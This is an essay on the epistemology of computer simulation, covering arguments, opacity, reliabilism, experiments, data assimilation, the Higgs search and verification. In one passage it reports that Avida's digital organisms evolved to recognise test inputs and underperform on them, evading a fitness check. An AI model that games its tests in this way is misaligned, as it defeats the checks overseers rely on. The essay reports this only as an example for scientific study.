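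|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1 | 0 − 0.1 × sin(1) = −0.0841 |
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.1 × (−0.0841) = 0.9916 | −0.0841 − 0.1 × sin(1) = −0.1683 |

Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion that after 0.2 seconds the gum is at an angle of 0.9916 and has a velocity of −0.1683.

A program consists of commands, and commands can't support one another the way premises support a conclusion. Beisbart therefore turns each command into a statement about the system being simulated. He adds that a program that predicted a system's behaviour as a black box, with no steps that stood for anything in the system, probably wouldn't count as a simulation.

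### Rounding and false premises

A real computer doesn't follow these premises exactly, because the sine of 1 has infinitely many decimals and a computer stores only some of them. A crude machine that rounded every angle and velocity to four decimal places before continuing would get a first velocity of −0.0841 and a second of −0.1682. But the premises imply a second velocity of about −0.16829, so they contradict the machine's result and can't support it. Ordinary computers keep about sixteen digits, which makes the discrepancy tiny but doesn't remove it.

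One solution would be to rewrite the premises so that they describe the machine's own arithmetic. This is hard because the order of additions can change the result on a computer. If a machine with sixteen digits adds 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ and then subtracts 10¹⁰, it gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 10⁻¹⁰. The premises would have to specify the order of operations in every sum, which even the scientist who wrote the program usually doesn't know. Beisbart prefers to weaken the conclusion to the claim that the angle and velocity take *approximately* the values the computer prints. He concedes that this is vague and that scientists can often only estimate the size of the error.

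The premises are a bigger problem than the rounding. P3 and P4 are false of any real piece of gum, since its velocity changes throughout each tenth of a second, not just at the end. The original equation gives an angle of about 0.983 after 0.2 seconds, while the program gives 0.9916. That equation isn't strictly true either, because it ignores the air and any stretching of the thread. Other simulations idealise far more. Cosmologists trace the distribution of matter in the universe by following artificial particles that nobody thinks exist. An argument with false premises doesn't normally give anyone knowledge of its conclusion, so how could we learn about the real universe from such a run?

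Beisbart offers two repairs. Scientists can treat the argument as one about a model, such as a universe of artificial particles, and use a further argument to apply the result to the target. Or they can rewrite the premises to state that the target behaves approximately as if it followed the program's rules, which may well be true.

The second repair is risky for long runs of a chaotic system, because small errors soon grow too large for the program to track the target even approximately. Beisbart's example, a periodically pushed pendulum, is chaotic for some settings. In such cases it seems better to draw a conclusion about the model and argue separately about which of its features the real system shares.

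### What the computer contributes

If a simulation run is an argument, computers are dispensable in principle. Beisbart holds that a person could gain the same knowledge by thinking through the argument, though he agrees with Humphreys that this is often impossible in practice. As far as content goes, his view supports Klir's.

Beisbart states the result of a run as a conditional: if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. A scientist can accept this without believing either part. If she is sure of the premises, she can assert the conclusion. If she knows that the conclusion is false, she can infer that at least one premise is false. For example, a precise camera might show the gum at 0.983 after 0.2 seconds, when she knows that rounding can't explain the difference. The run doesn't show which premise is false, and a large simulation has many candidates.

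The claim that computers are dispensable assumes that someone working without one knows the premises. Beisbart's example is a team of meteorologists who know both the model and the state of the atmosphere. Sam, who reads the agency's heat forecast, knows neither. The argument view explains how the forecast follows from what the agency knows, but a separate explanation is needed for why Sam is justified in believing it.

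The practice thesis raises the question of who carries out the argument. The scientist doesn't go through the steps in her head, and Beisbart doesn't want to assume that computers think. He appeals to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *extended mind hypothesis*, which says that a person's thinking can take place partly outside the head. On this view, when Peter multiplies 134 by 4.5 on a pocket calculator, he and the calculator form a system that works out the answer, 603. Likewise, the scientist and her computer form a system that reasons through the pendulum argument. The computer updates the numbers, which are about a pendulum because of the scientist's beliefs.

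Beisbart also borrows Ralph Wedgwood's theory that a person reasons from some beliefs to a new one only if those beliefs produce the new one because they make it rational. Beisbart thinks a run satisfies this condition because the scientist endorses the program's rules, and the system wouldn't make an inference that she considered illegitimate. This is the weakest part of his case, because if she had typed a plus sign instead of the minus in P4, the computer would have made the inference anyway, although she would have rejected it if she had noticed. Beisbart admits that scientists' false beliefs about their programs create problems for his account and leaves them for later work. He also allows that the practice thesis may be true only if we stretch the notion of reasoning a little. The reconstruction thesis could be correct even if the practice thesis is not.

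### Arguments that use random numbers

Monte Carlo methods look like a counterexample to the view that simulation runs are arguments, because they use random numbers, and we don't infer random outcomes from premises. Humphreys has argued that these methods fall between experiment and ordinary numerical calculation. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, reply that using random numbers makes very little difference to whether a simulation is an inference.

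One of Beisbart and Norton's examples estimates π/4, the average height of the curve √(1 − x²) between x = 0 and x = 1. The program picks values of x at random, calculates the height at each and averages the heights. They generated the random numbers with a formula that computes each number from the previous one, starting once from 0 and once from 1.

| Starting number | 100 values | 1,000 values | 10,000 values |
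|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8163 | 0.7959 | 0.7851 |
| 1 | 0.7733 | 0.7749 | 0.7875 |

The true value is about 0.7854. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values, falling from about 0.02 for a hundred values to about 0.002 for ten thousand.

Beisbart and Norton find two arguments here. The first is the arithmetic, which shows that the average of these particular heights is, say, 0.7851. The second, which is about the arithmetic, is that π/4 is very probably close to 0.7851 because the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average over a large, evenly spread set is very probably close to the true value.

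The same analysis applies to physical systems, such as a pollen grain moving in a random zigzag in water. To estimate the grain's average position after 1,000 steps, a program adds up 1,000 random steps to get one possible path, repeats this many times, and averages the end points. Each path is a chain of deductions from a starting point and a list of steps. A second argument connects the average end point of these paths with the average over all possible paths.

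Some programs take their random numbers from a physical device, such as a Geiger counter next to a radioactive source. Beisbart and Norton deny that this makes the run an experiment, because the scientist learns nothing new about the device. She only needs the numbers to have the right distribution, which she must know beforehand, and a roulette wheel or a formula would do just as well. But Beisbart and Norton wouldn't object to calling the run an experiment if a device produced suitable numbers and nobody knew their distribution.

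The philosopher Florian Boge rejected the argument view in a 2019 paper, *Why computer simulations are not inferences, and in what sense they are experiments*. He granted that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but argued that they don't share the pragmatics or the epistemology of arguments. The epistemological objection is more serious for Beisbart. Readers of Galileo's argument have a reason to accept its conclusion because they can see that each step follows, but nobody can do this for a simulation run of a billion steps.

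### Steps that nobody can follow

Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, those that affect whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, interpret knowing them all as being able to access and check every step of the justification.

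Anyone with a calculator can check the two steps in the table. But if the program uses intervals of a hundred-thousandth of a second and follows the gum for ten minutes, it takes 60 million steps, far too many for anyone to check.

Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that well-designed programs consist of separate modules in which people can find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one part of a system from people working on another. Both points seem right. Modules make it easier to find a misplaced minus sign, but a person still can't check 60 million steps.

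Beisbart and Norton answer that an argument doesn't have to be comprehensible to humans. They compare simulations to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. A computer solved about 100,000 separate problems for the proof, and twelve referees who checked it over four years couldn't confirm that all of it was correct. This supports the claim that an argument can exist even if nobody can follow it, but the referees had trouble knowing whether the argument was a good one.

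Beisbart (2017), in *Advancing knowledge through computer simulations?*, accepts that to gain knowledge from a run, a person needs not only the inference but also reasons to believe that the right sort of inference took place. Suppose a scientist is 95 percent sure of her premises and, independently, 98 percent sure that the program drew the right conclusion from them. Together these support the conclusion only to about 93 percent, even if it does follow from the premises. Users of simulations should often have some doubt about the program's inference, which a logically omniscient reasoner wouldn't have.

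### Trust without checking

People usually rely on memory and on what others tell them without evidence that these sources are reliable. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that they are entitled to do so, as long as nothing counts against it, because most ordinary knowledge would otherwise be impossible. He extended this *epistemic entitlement* to computer-assisted mathematical proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms made a similar case for simulations. They argued that a chain of warrants leads from the experts who build a simulation, through its methods and the mathematics behind them, to its output, so a user can rely on the output without retracing the chain.

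According to the encyclopedia, Beisbart takes a similar view in a 2017 paper, where he says we can trust simulations as we trust the senses or testimony, on the assumption that they work. This fits awkwardly with his demand for reasons to believe that the right inference took place, because someone who must have such reasons isn't relying on entitlement alone.

Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, object to extending Burge's account in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Burge treats a computer-assisted proof as a *transparent conveyor*, which passes on mathematical justification without adding a different kind. But someone who relies on a simulation's output is relying on much more than mathematics. A climate model, for instance, contains rough rules for clouds, and the settings of those rules may depend on practical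 constraints as well as on theory.

Beisbart could reply that the rules for clouds are further premises, which scientists have to justify like any others. But Symons and Alvarado also argue that a machine isn't trustworthy just because its makers or methods are. Even though arithmetic is sound, we want evidence that a person can add before we trust their sums, and the same should go for a program. This objection is harder to answer because it concerns the step from premises to conclusion, and no premise about clouds can show that the code has no mistakes. Symons and Alvarado conclude that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory.

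Durán and Formanek propose an alternative called *computational reliabilism*, which adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but a reliable machine will probably make the next cup good too. Similarly, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if she can't check the steps.

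Goldman's theory doesn't require her to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this of scientists, and they list four sources of support:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which tests whether models with different structures give the same result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful simulations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own and think verification and validation are stronger. Each source of support needs support in turn. For example, scientists can't trust a run of Schelling's segregation model if a faulty random number generator chose the starting positions. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they can't say where this chain of support ends.

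Their account fits Sam well. He has looked up how often the agency's two-day forecasts were right and doesn't need to know anything about the equations. The account is less helpful for Sarah, the astrophysicist who simulated an undiscovered planet, because nobody can look up how often simulations of such planets have been right. She has to rely on her equations, her checks of the program and perhaps other people's models. Agreement between models is only modest evidence if they share an assumption that might be false.

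The argument view also leaves out the role of a track record. Sam believes Thursday's forecast mostly because of the agency's past successes, which aren't among the forecast's premises. So even if the forecast contains nothing beyond its premises, the justification for believing it can come from outside them.

### Reliable for whom

Durán has since extended computational reliabilism from simulations to algorithms in general, as a way to justify their results without explaining their inner workings. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea but argue that it is a mistake to call a program reliable without considering who uses it. They hold that the whole process by which someone forms a belief must be reliable, including how that person interprets the output.

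Their example is a rescue robot that helps emergency services explore dangerous buildings by mapping the radiation inside. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects. A police officer who knows this will be cautious in a contaminated laboratory, where the radiation may come from something else. An untrained officer might see a clear map and conclude that the room is safe. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one officer and an unreliable one for the other.

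Schmidt and Blatt add that the required reliability depends on what is at stake. An error rate that would be fine for a map of office temperatures could be unacceptable for a map of radiation. The kind of error also matters, and a single percentage of correct results would hide it. If the robot wrongly reports radiation in one room out of a hundred, it wastes time, but missing radiation that often could kill someone.

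Few users can assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would have to describe to the certifiers the system's main parts, how they interact and what problems the developers foresee. In some cases certifiers should also test people using the system, in something like a clinical trial. For the robot, they could ask officers to judge rooms from its map and compare those judgements with radiation readings taken by other means.

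## Whether simulations are experiments

If a simulation run is an argument, as Beisbart holds, it should be quite different from an experiment. Yet scientists often describe simulations as experiments. Biologists call theirs experiments "in silico", and other researchers speak of numerical experiments or virtual laboratories. They talk this way because working with a simulation can resemble experimenting. A cosmologist whose simulated galaxies come out wrong might change the starting distribution of matter and run the program again, much as a chemist might adjust a mixture. If simulations were experiments, Simon's question would be easy to answer, because experiments can produce new knowledge.

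The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims. The *identity thesis* is that simulation studies are literally experiments. The *dependence thesis* is that simulations can justify beliefs about the world because they are experiments. In its strongest form, the dependence thesis is that simulations couldn't justify any belief about the world if they weren't experiments. Someone can accept either thesis and reject the other.

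Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe accepted both in 2001, in a defence of atmospheric modelling. (This is not the John Norton who wrote about thought experiments.) They required formal relations between the physical system, a base model of it and the computer running the program. Roughly, the states of each must map onto the states of the next, as the states of the one-cell box mapped onto those of the two-cell box. If the mapping holds from the atmosphere through to the computer, they argued, scientists can use the computer as an instrument for detecting what happens in the atmosphere.

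The encyclopedia objects that few real simulations meet these conditions, because nearly all of them idealise and approximate. Even the pond example would meet them only if the water moved exactly one tenth of the way towards the air temperature every hour, and a real pond also gains heat from the sun and loses it by evaporation. When the conditions are met, someone who watches the one-cell box can still tell what the two-cell box is doing only if she already knows that their states correspond. She has to learn that in some other way, and her justification depends on it.

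### What the experiment would be on

Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, holds that a person experiments on something only if she intervenes on it, observes it, and does both mainly to find out how it reacts. A potter who shapes clay and watches it closely normally isn't experimenting, because he does so to make a better pot. If a simulation is an experiment, it must be an experiment on something, and Beisbart finds only two candidates, the computer and the target system.

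Parker (2009) argues in *Does matter really matter?* that simulation studies are, in a straightforward sense, material experiments on the computer, because the scientist sets up a physical machine and sees what it does. She thinks philosophers who forget this will overlook practical problems such as hardware failures.

Beisbart replies that the scientist usually doesn't observe the computer in the relevant sense. Suppose she reads "1.2" on a printout as the surface temperature, in some unit, of a simulated star. She has learned something about the simulated star, but probably couldn't say anything about the electrical state of the processor. If she sent the job to a large network, she might not even know which machine ran it. We also worry about hardware failures when we look up a stored file, which nobody calls an experiment.

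Whether a scientist who reads a printout has observed the computer depends partly on what counts as the computer. If the printout is part of it, she has observed part of the computer, as Beisbart acknowledges. But settling this wouldn't help much with the dependence thesis. Beisbart imagines a mathematical genius who can carry out any program in a few seconds, making the same kinds of error as a computer. Scientists could use her answers for the same purposes as a simulation's, and would have the same worries about them. Since her calculation isn't an experiment on anything, the value of the results can't come from their being experimental. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2008), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, similarly hold that what we can learn about a target from a simulation depends on what the simulation's symbols represent, and that a physical machine isn't necessary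 for this.

The other candidate is the target system, and Morrison is sympathetic to this option. She argues that some simulation outputs should count as measurements, since ordinary measurement also relies heavily on models. But a cosmologist who changes a number in her program and reads the output does not move or observe any matter in the real universe.

Beisbart adds an argument about studies that are *over-controlled*, meaning that the assumptions needed to set them up already imply their results. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, a substance that many physicists believed carried light. They needed many assumptions to build and interpret their apparatus, but those assumptions didn't imply what they would find. A programmer simulating the experiment would have to assume, at least implicitly, that the earth moves through an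 ether or that it doesn't, and the result would follow from that assumption.

Beisbart argues that an experimenter doesn't need to know the laws that imply her result, even if she sometimes does. A physicist can pour a fluid through a pipe without having heard of the equations that govern it, whereas a simulation of the fluid can't run until somebody has put the equations in. It follows that a simulation can't by itself refute a set of assumptions about the world. Someone also needs either data that conflict with its output or independent reasons to trust its model. Arnold (2011) expresses a similar view in his title, *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*.

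Beisbart argues that simulations seem so much like experiments because they often *model* experiments. Choosing the starting conditions stands in for an intervention, and reading the output stands in for an observation. He says a modelled experiment is no more an experiment than fake snow is snow. Not every simulation models an experiment, however. For example, forecasters who start a run from the actual state of the atmosphere aren't modelling an intervention.

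### Shared material and shared kinds

Experimenters, like simulators, sometimes study one thing to learn about another. Gregor Mendel bred peas to learn about heredity in general, and Galileo rolled balls down slopes to learn about free fall. Both had to argue for the *external validity* of their studies, the degree to which the findings held outside them, and a simulator has to do the same. Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch wrote that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest while a simulator experiments with a model, but that distinction doesn't hold for experiments like these.

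Isabelle Peschard defends a version of the distinction between simulations and experiments. A biologist may experiment on worms because she hopes to understand how genes work in all animals, but she learns about worms first, whereas meteorologists who simulate a storm don't learn about computers first. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this is mostly a matter of terminology, since one could say that the meteorologists are studying the computer and that the storm is their reason for studying it. I think the difference is more substantial, because the biologist has still discovered something about a living creature if worms turn out to be unlike other animals, while the meteorologists have learned only about their model if the simulated storm turns out to be unlike real ones.

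The philosopher Francesco Guala and the historian of economics Mary Morgan hold that the object of an experiment is made of the same material as the target, while a simulation resembles its target only in form. For example, an economist who wants to know how people bargain can put real people in a laboratory. Morgan concludes that experiments can better justify claims about the world than simulations can, so she rejects the identity thesis but seems to accept a form of the dependence thesis.

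Sharing a material is sometimes irrelevant, though. An engineer who simulates a new silicon device on an ordinary computer uses a silicon processor, but this doesn't make her simulation an experiment on the device. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, shows that shared material isn't always what makes real experiments informative either. In 1988 Richard Lenski's group founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve in identical flasks. The populations passed 50,000 generations in 2010.

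In three of the populations, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold. Researchers found the mechanism and suggested that it might also explain high mutation rates in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. For this inference, it matters that the laboratory bacteria are the same kind of organism as the target, or a close relative. In the same experiment, Lenski's group also noticed that average cell size increased in steps. In one population, it stayed constant for 300 generations, rose by more than 25 percent over the next 100, and then stayed constant for another 300. The group suggested that the same process, in which rare beneficial mutations spread quickly, might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. This second inference depends on how rare such mutations were and how stable the environment was, and hardly at all on what the extinct organisms were made of.

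Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, agrees that shared material isn't what matters but still thinks experiments have an advantage. Her main example is an experiment from around 1909, in which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at very thin gold foil and found that a few bounced almost straight back. Ernest Rutherford later explained this by proposing that atoms have a nucleus. When Geiger and Marsden did the experiment, nobody knew how positive charge was distributed inside an atom. They didn't need to know, because the gold atoms deflected the particles anyway.

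A physicist in 1909 with a modern computer but only the physics of the time could program the known mass and charge of the alpha particles, but she would also have to assume some distribution of positive charge in the atom. She could spread the charge evenly, as in J. J. Thomson's model, or concentrate it in the centre, as in Rutherford's, and learn how particles would scatter from each kind of atom. However many distributions she tried, she would not find out how particles scatter from actual gold.

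An experimenter can let an object behave as it does without describing the mechanism, an advantage that Guala calls *black-boxing*. But she needs a reason to think that her sample has the same hidden features as the target, and Roush argues that shared material can't provide one. A ball and a tyre may both be made of rubber and behave very differently. Geiger and Marsden could generalise from their gold foil because gold is a *natural kind*, whose members share even properties that nobody has discovered. Manufactured kinds can also support generalisation. Because a factory makes all tyres of one model in the same way, testers can drive on a few and predict how the others will grip a wet road, even if the composition of the rubber is a trade secret.

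Roush compares an experiment and a simulation that address the same question, run by people with equal skill and the same background knowledge. She argues that the experiment is better if the answer depends on a factor unknown to them, and if the sample and the target belong to a kind whose members share that factor. The experiment has no such advantage if they already know everything relevant, though it could correct them if they only believe they do.

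### Planets and available experiments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the solar system to argue against a general preference for experiments. A simulation based on our best models of celestial mechanics will represent the planets' orbits more accurately than any experiment. Nobody can set up a second solar system, and a laboratory model of metal balls would be a poor guide, even though the balls are more like planets than a computer is. The example fits Parker's view that what matters is whether a study resembles its target in the relevant respects, which a program can sometimes do better than a physical object.

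Roush discusses similar examples from Parker and Winsberg, in which a simulation does better than a physical model of the weather or of a black hole. She replies that they compare a good simulation with the experiments people can currently do. By her argument, if someone could experiment on real planets, and something unknown affected their orbits, that experiment would be better. I don't think she and Parker disagree about much here. Parker is right about the choice scientists actually face, and Roush's view explains why the planetary simulation works so well. Astronomers know nearly everything that determines the answer. They learned it from centuries of observing the sky, and those observations also supply the starting positions for each run.

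Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, rejects both Gilbert and Troitzsch's distinction and the appeal to material. He thinks the fundamental difference between simulations and experiments is the background knowledge people use to argue for external validity. In the planetary case, astronomers argue from what they know about how to model gravity. Geiger and Marsden could argue from the fact that their foil was gold. Winsberg also accepts that experiments and observations come first in one respect, since people trust their model-building methods only because those methods have passed tests against the world. This doesn't mean that a particular experiment done today will be more informative than a particular simulation.

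### Surprise and its source

Another difference, according to Morgan, is that models can only surprise us, while experiments can also *confound* us. A model may do something its builder didn't expect, but she can trace the result back to what she put in. The people in an economic experiment may do something that the economist's theory can't account for at all.

Parke replies that modellers often don't know their own models very well. They may not have written all the code, and even someone who knows every rule and starting value can't foresee all the consequences. One of her examples is Avida, a program in which "digital organisms" copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer memory. Researchers wanted a population that couldn't adapt, so whenever a mutant appeared, they ran a copy of it in a separate test environment and killed the original if the mutation had made it fitter. The population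 kept adapting. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and perform worse when they received them, so the test no longer picked out the fitter mutants.

Parke compares this with Barbara McClintock's work on maize. While trying to explain the patterns on the plants, McClintock discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, though biologists had believed that their positions were fixed. The moving genes were already in the maize, and nobody had put them there. Parke thinks simulations can also contain hidden mechanisms of a sort, such as simple local rules that turn out to be enough to produce familiar social patterns. But she grants that studies of material systems are arguably much better for finding mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals.

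She also objects to distinguishing experiments from simulations by how researchers react. The same study could then be an experiment for one person and a simulation for a better-informed colleague. Adrian Currie, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, avoids this by looking at where surprises come from. Some come from working out what our theories imply, and others from bringing theoretical knowledge into contact with the world. He thinks only the second kind is distinctive of experiments, and he defines surprise by the progress it brings, not by anyone's feelings.

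I think Currie's version is the best of the three. A logically omniscient reasoner who had Avida's code, its starting population and its random numbers would have known that the organisms would evade the test. The same reasoner could have known everything in the genetics textbooks of McClintock's time and still have been wrong about maize. Experiments therefore have a source of new knowledge that simulations lack, but that doesn't make every experiment more useful than every simulation. Parke points out that someone testing a precise hypothesis uses controls partly to prevent surprises.

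The philosopher Julie Jebeile doubts that the resemblance between simulations and experiments explains how either produces new knowledge. She argues that the similarities lead people to interact with a simulation as they would with an experiment, but don't make it informative. She holds that both yield new knowledge under the same epistemic circumstances, whatever features they share. That amounts to rejecting the dependence thesis. It fits the planetary case well, since an astronomer can learn from a run where Mars will be without first deciding whether the run was an experiment.

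### Combining forecasts with readings

Scientists often use simulation and observation together, and it can be hard to tell what each contributes. Weather services combine the two several times a day in a procedure called *data assimilation*, which estimates the present state of the atmosphere. Each forecast starts from that estimate.

Suppose a run started six hours ago predicts that a town is now at 20 °C, and such predictions are typically off by about 2 degrees. A thermometer in the town reads 23 °C and is typically off by about 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best way to combine the figures is to move from the forecast towards the reading by a fraction that depends on the squares of the errors:

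20 + 2²/(2² + 1²) × (23 − 20) = 22.4 °C.

The new estimate is typically off by about 0.9 degrees, so it is better than either figure alone. (These numbers are invented, and real systems combine millions of readings at once.)

A nearby valley has no thermometer. The run puts it at 18 °C, also with a typical error of 2 degrees. Suppose that when the model is too cold in the town it tends to be too cold in the valley as well, with a correlation of 0.75 between the errors. The reading in the town then changes the estimate for the valley:

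18 + (0.75 × 2 × 2)/(2² + 1²) × (23 − 20) = 19.8 °C.

The only new measurement in either calculation is the 23. The 20 and the 18 come from the model and the earlier readings it started from. For instance, weather stations further west may have recorded a warm wind yesterday, which reached the town overnight in the simulation. The typical errors and the correlation come from past comparisons between forecasts and readings, or from many runs of the model with slightly different starting points.

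Data assimilation isn't an experiment by Beisbart's standard, because nobody has observed the valley or intervened on the weather. But the final estimates aren't over-controlled. The model implied 18 °C for the valley, and the estimate became 19.8 because the air in the town was warmer than the model implied. If the thermometer had read 17 °C, the same procedure would have given 16.2. If the correlation is wrong, however, an accurate reading in the town could make the estimate for the valley worse.

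### Finding the Higgs boson

The search for the Higgs boson was clearly an experiment, since physicists collided protons in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva and recorded what came out. It also relied heavily on simulation. Massimi and Bhimji (2015), in *Computer simulations and experiments*, describe how the team that runs ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, simulated more than 10 billion collisions on a network of over 100,000 computing cores.

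A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so physicists look for the particles it decays into. These are sometimes two photons and sometimes four leptons, a family of particles that includes electrons. Physicists can calculate the mass of whatever produced these particles from their energies and directions. Other known processes, together called the *background*, produce the same particles. ATLAS recorded more events with a mass near 125 GeV (GeV is a unit physicists use for the mass of particles) than the background could account for, and this excess was the evidence for a new particle.

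Each simulated collision goes through three stages. First, a program uses theory to generate a random list of particles that a collision might produce. Another program then calculates the signals those particles would cause in the detector, using a detailed description of its materials and electronics. Finally, the software that physicists use on real signals reconstructs the particles from the simulated ones. The software therefore makes the same kinds of mistake in both cases. If it finds only half of the simulated tracks, for example, physicists know to double the number it finds in real collisions.

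The two searches used these simulations differently.

| Part of the result | Four leptons | Two photons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events at each mass | Real collisions | Real collisions |
| Shape of the background | Simulation | Curve fitted to real collisions away from 125 GeV, checked with simulation |
| Size of the background | Theory for one part; for the rest, real collisions selected so that they contain no Higgs bosons | The same fitted curve |
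| Mass of the new particle | Real collisions compared with simulated Higgs bosons | Real collisions compared with simulated Higgs bosons |

The two-photon search had so many events that physicists could draw the background curve through the real data on either side of 125 GeV and continue it underneath the bump. The four-lepton search had far fewer, and many different curves would have fitted them. Simulating more events takes only computer time, so simulation gave a more precise background. Using this background, the ATLAS team calculated that the background alone had less than one chance in a billion of producing the four-lepton data. That figure depends on the simulation as well as the collisions, since an error in the simulated background would change it.

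Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Morrison wrote that the discovery "was only possible using simulation", a claim that HLRS's *The (un)necessity of computer simulations* quotes and questions. Objecting to her earlier work, Ronald Giere had argued that a real measurement requires a causal connection with the target. A pendulum can measure gravity because the earth pulls on it, but a computer model of a pendulum has no such connection. Massimi and Bhimji answer that causal contact isn't enough for a measurement. Someone who pushes a coffee cup across a table is in contact with it, but measures nothing unless she also has a model that relates the push to some quantity. They conclude that the simulations in the Higgs search were on a par with experiments, though they add, against Morrison, that the two-photon search didn't need a simulated background.

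The table supports a more limited conclusion. Physicists could use either a simulated or a measured background, whichever was more precise, but they had to measure the number of events. A simulation produces a bump only if it includes Higgs bosons, whether or not the particle exists. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) also examines work at the collider and sets out seven requirements that a simulation must meet before it can stand in for an experiment. It argues that even simulations that meet them aren't on a par with material measurements.

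The ATLAS team needed both simulations and real collisions to measure the mass of the Higgs boson. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, didn't predict the mass, so no simulation based on that theory could have supplied it. The team simulated what the detector would record for Higgs bosons of many different masses, interpolated between them, and found that a mass of about 125 GeV best matched the real collisions.

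## Checking results against the equations and the world

Simulated collisions supplied part of the evidence for the Higgs boson, so a programming error could have led physicists to a false conclusion about the world. Klir's principle concerns runs that correctly derive behaviour from structure, but real runs sometimes fail to do that. Modellers use verification to catch such failures, and validation to catch equations that describe the target system badly.

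### A spring that gains energy

Imagine a weight on a frictionless spring. In suitable units, its position x and velocity v change at the rates

x′ = v, v′ = −x,

and its energy is (x² + v²)/2. Under these equations the energy never changes. If someone pulls the weight out to x = 1 and lets go, it swings between 1 and −1 forever.

Euler's method, which Beisbart used for his pendulum, moves forward in steps of length dt. The new position is x + dt·v and the new velocity is v − dt·x. Squaring both and adding them gives

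(x + dt·v)² + (v − dt·x)² = (1 + dt²)(x² + v²),

because the terms containing x·v cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + dt². A step of 0.1 adds only 1 percent, but the gains compound.

| Length of step | Steps in ten time units | Final energy divided by starting energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.70 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.11 |
| 0.005 | 2,000 | 1.05 |

A computer with unlimited decimals would give the same figures, so rounding isn't the cause. Someone who saw only the first printout might think the spring had a motor. A run's output can therefore contain something the model doesn't imply, and in this case something the model rules out. Klir could correctly reply that the growth follows from the program's rules. But those rules aren't the description the modeller believed, and the extra content is just an error about springs.

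A modeller who didn't know the right answer could still detect the problem by repeating the run with shorter steps. Once the steps are short, halving them roughly halves the excess energy, from 0.105 to 0.051 in the last two rows. The theory of Euler's method predicts this pattern, so it is evidence that the results are approaching the true solution. She can also estimate that solution by doubling the second result and subtracting the first. This should remove most of the error, because the second error is about half the first, and it gives 2 × 1.0513 − 1.1052, or about 0.997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such convergence checks as probably the most important indirect way to verify a solution.

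But convergence doesn't show that the program is solving the right equations. If she had typed v′ = −1.1x by mistake, her results would have converged just as well, but on the motion of a stiffer spring. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes *solution verification*, which checks whether the intended algorithm gets close to the true solution, from *code verification*, which checks whether the code carries out that algorithm. Comparing the output with a known solution would expose her typing error, since the weight's position should be cos t. But people often simulate a case because nobody has a formula for it, and a program that gets easy cases right may still get that one wrong.

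*The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that people can carry out both kinds of verification with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck. This is plausible for a spring or a steel beam, but less so for a model of the whole atmosphere, where halving the time step and the distance between grid points in all three directions takes about sixteen times as much computing.

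### Ingredients that make the computation work

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, which may be many kilometres across, and computes average conditions in each. Clouds are often smaller than a box, and the average humidity alone doesn't determine how much of the box they cover. If cloud forms wherever the humidity reaches 100 percent, a box at 80 percent throughout has no cloud, but a box that is half at 100 percent and half at 60 percent is half cloudy, although its average is also 80 percent. Modellers use a simplified rule that makes cloudiness increase with average humidity, and they have to choose numbers for it that the basic physics doesn't supply. Climate scientists call this *parameterisation*, and they treat falling raindrops and the passage of radiation through the air in the same way.

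Turbulence poses the same problem. Large swirls in a fluid break up into smaller ones, which lose their energy to friction, but the smallest swirls fit inside a single box, so the program can't represent them. Modellers often compensate by making the simulated fluid thicker than the real one. This added *eddy viscosity* drains energy from the large swirls about as fast as the missing small ones would have. The mathematician John von Neumann used a similar device, artificial viscosity, to simulate shock waves realistically.

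The first simulation of the global atmosphere is a more disputed example. *Validation of Simulation* (Küppers and Lenhard, 2005) describes how the meteorologist Norman Phillips built it in 1955 with only six basic equations. Experts had doubted that so simple a model could work, but it reproduced the main patterns of wind and pressure, including the belt of westerly winds. After about four simulated weeks, though, the energy rose sharply and the patterns broke down into chaos. Phillips blamed the errors that come from replacing continuous equations with steps on a grid, the same general kind of error that gives the spring its extra energy.

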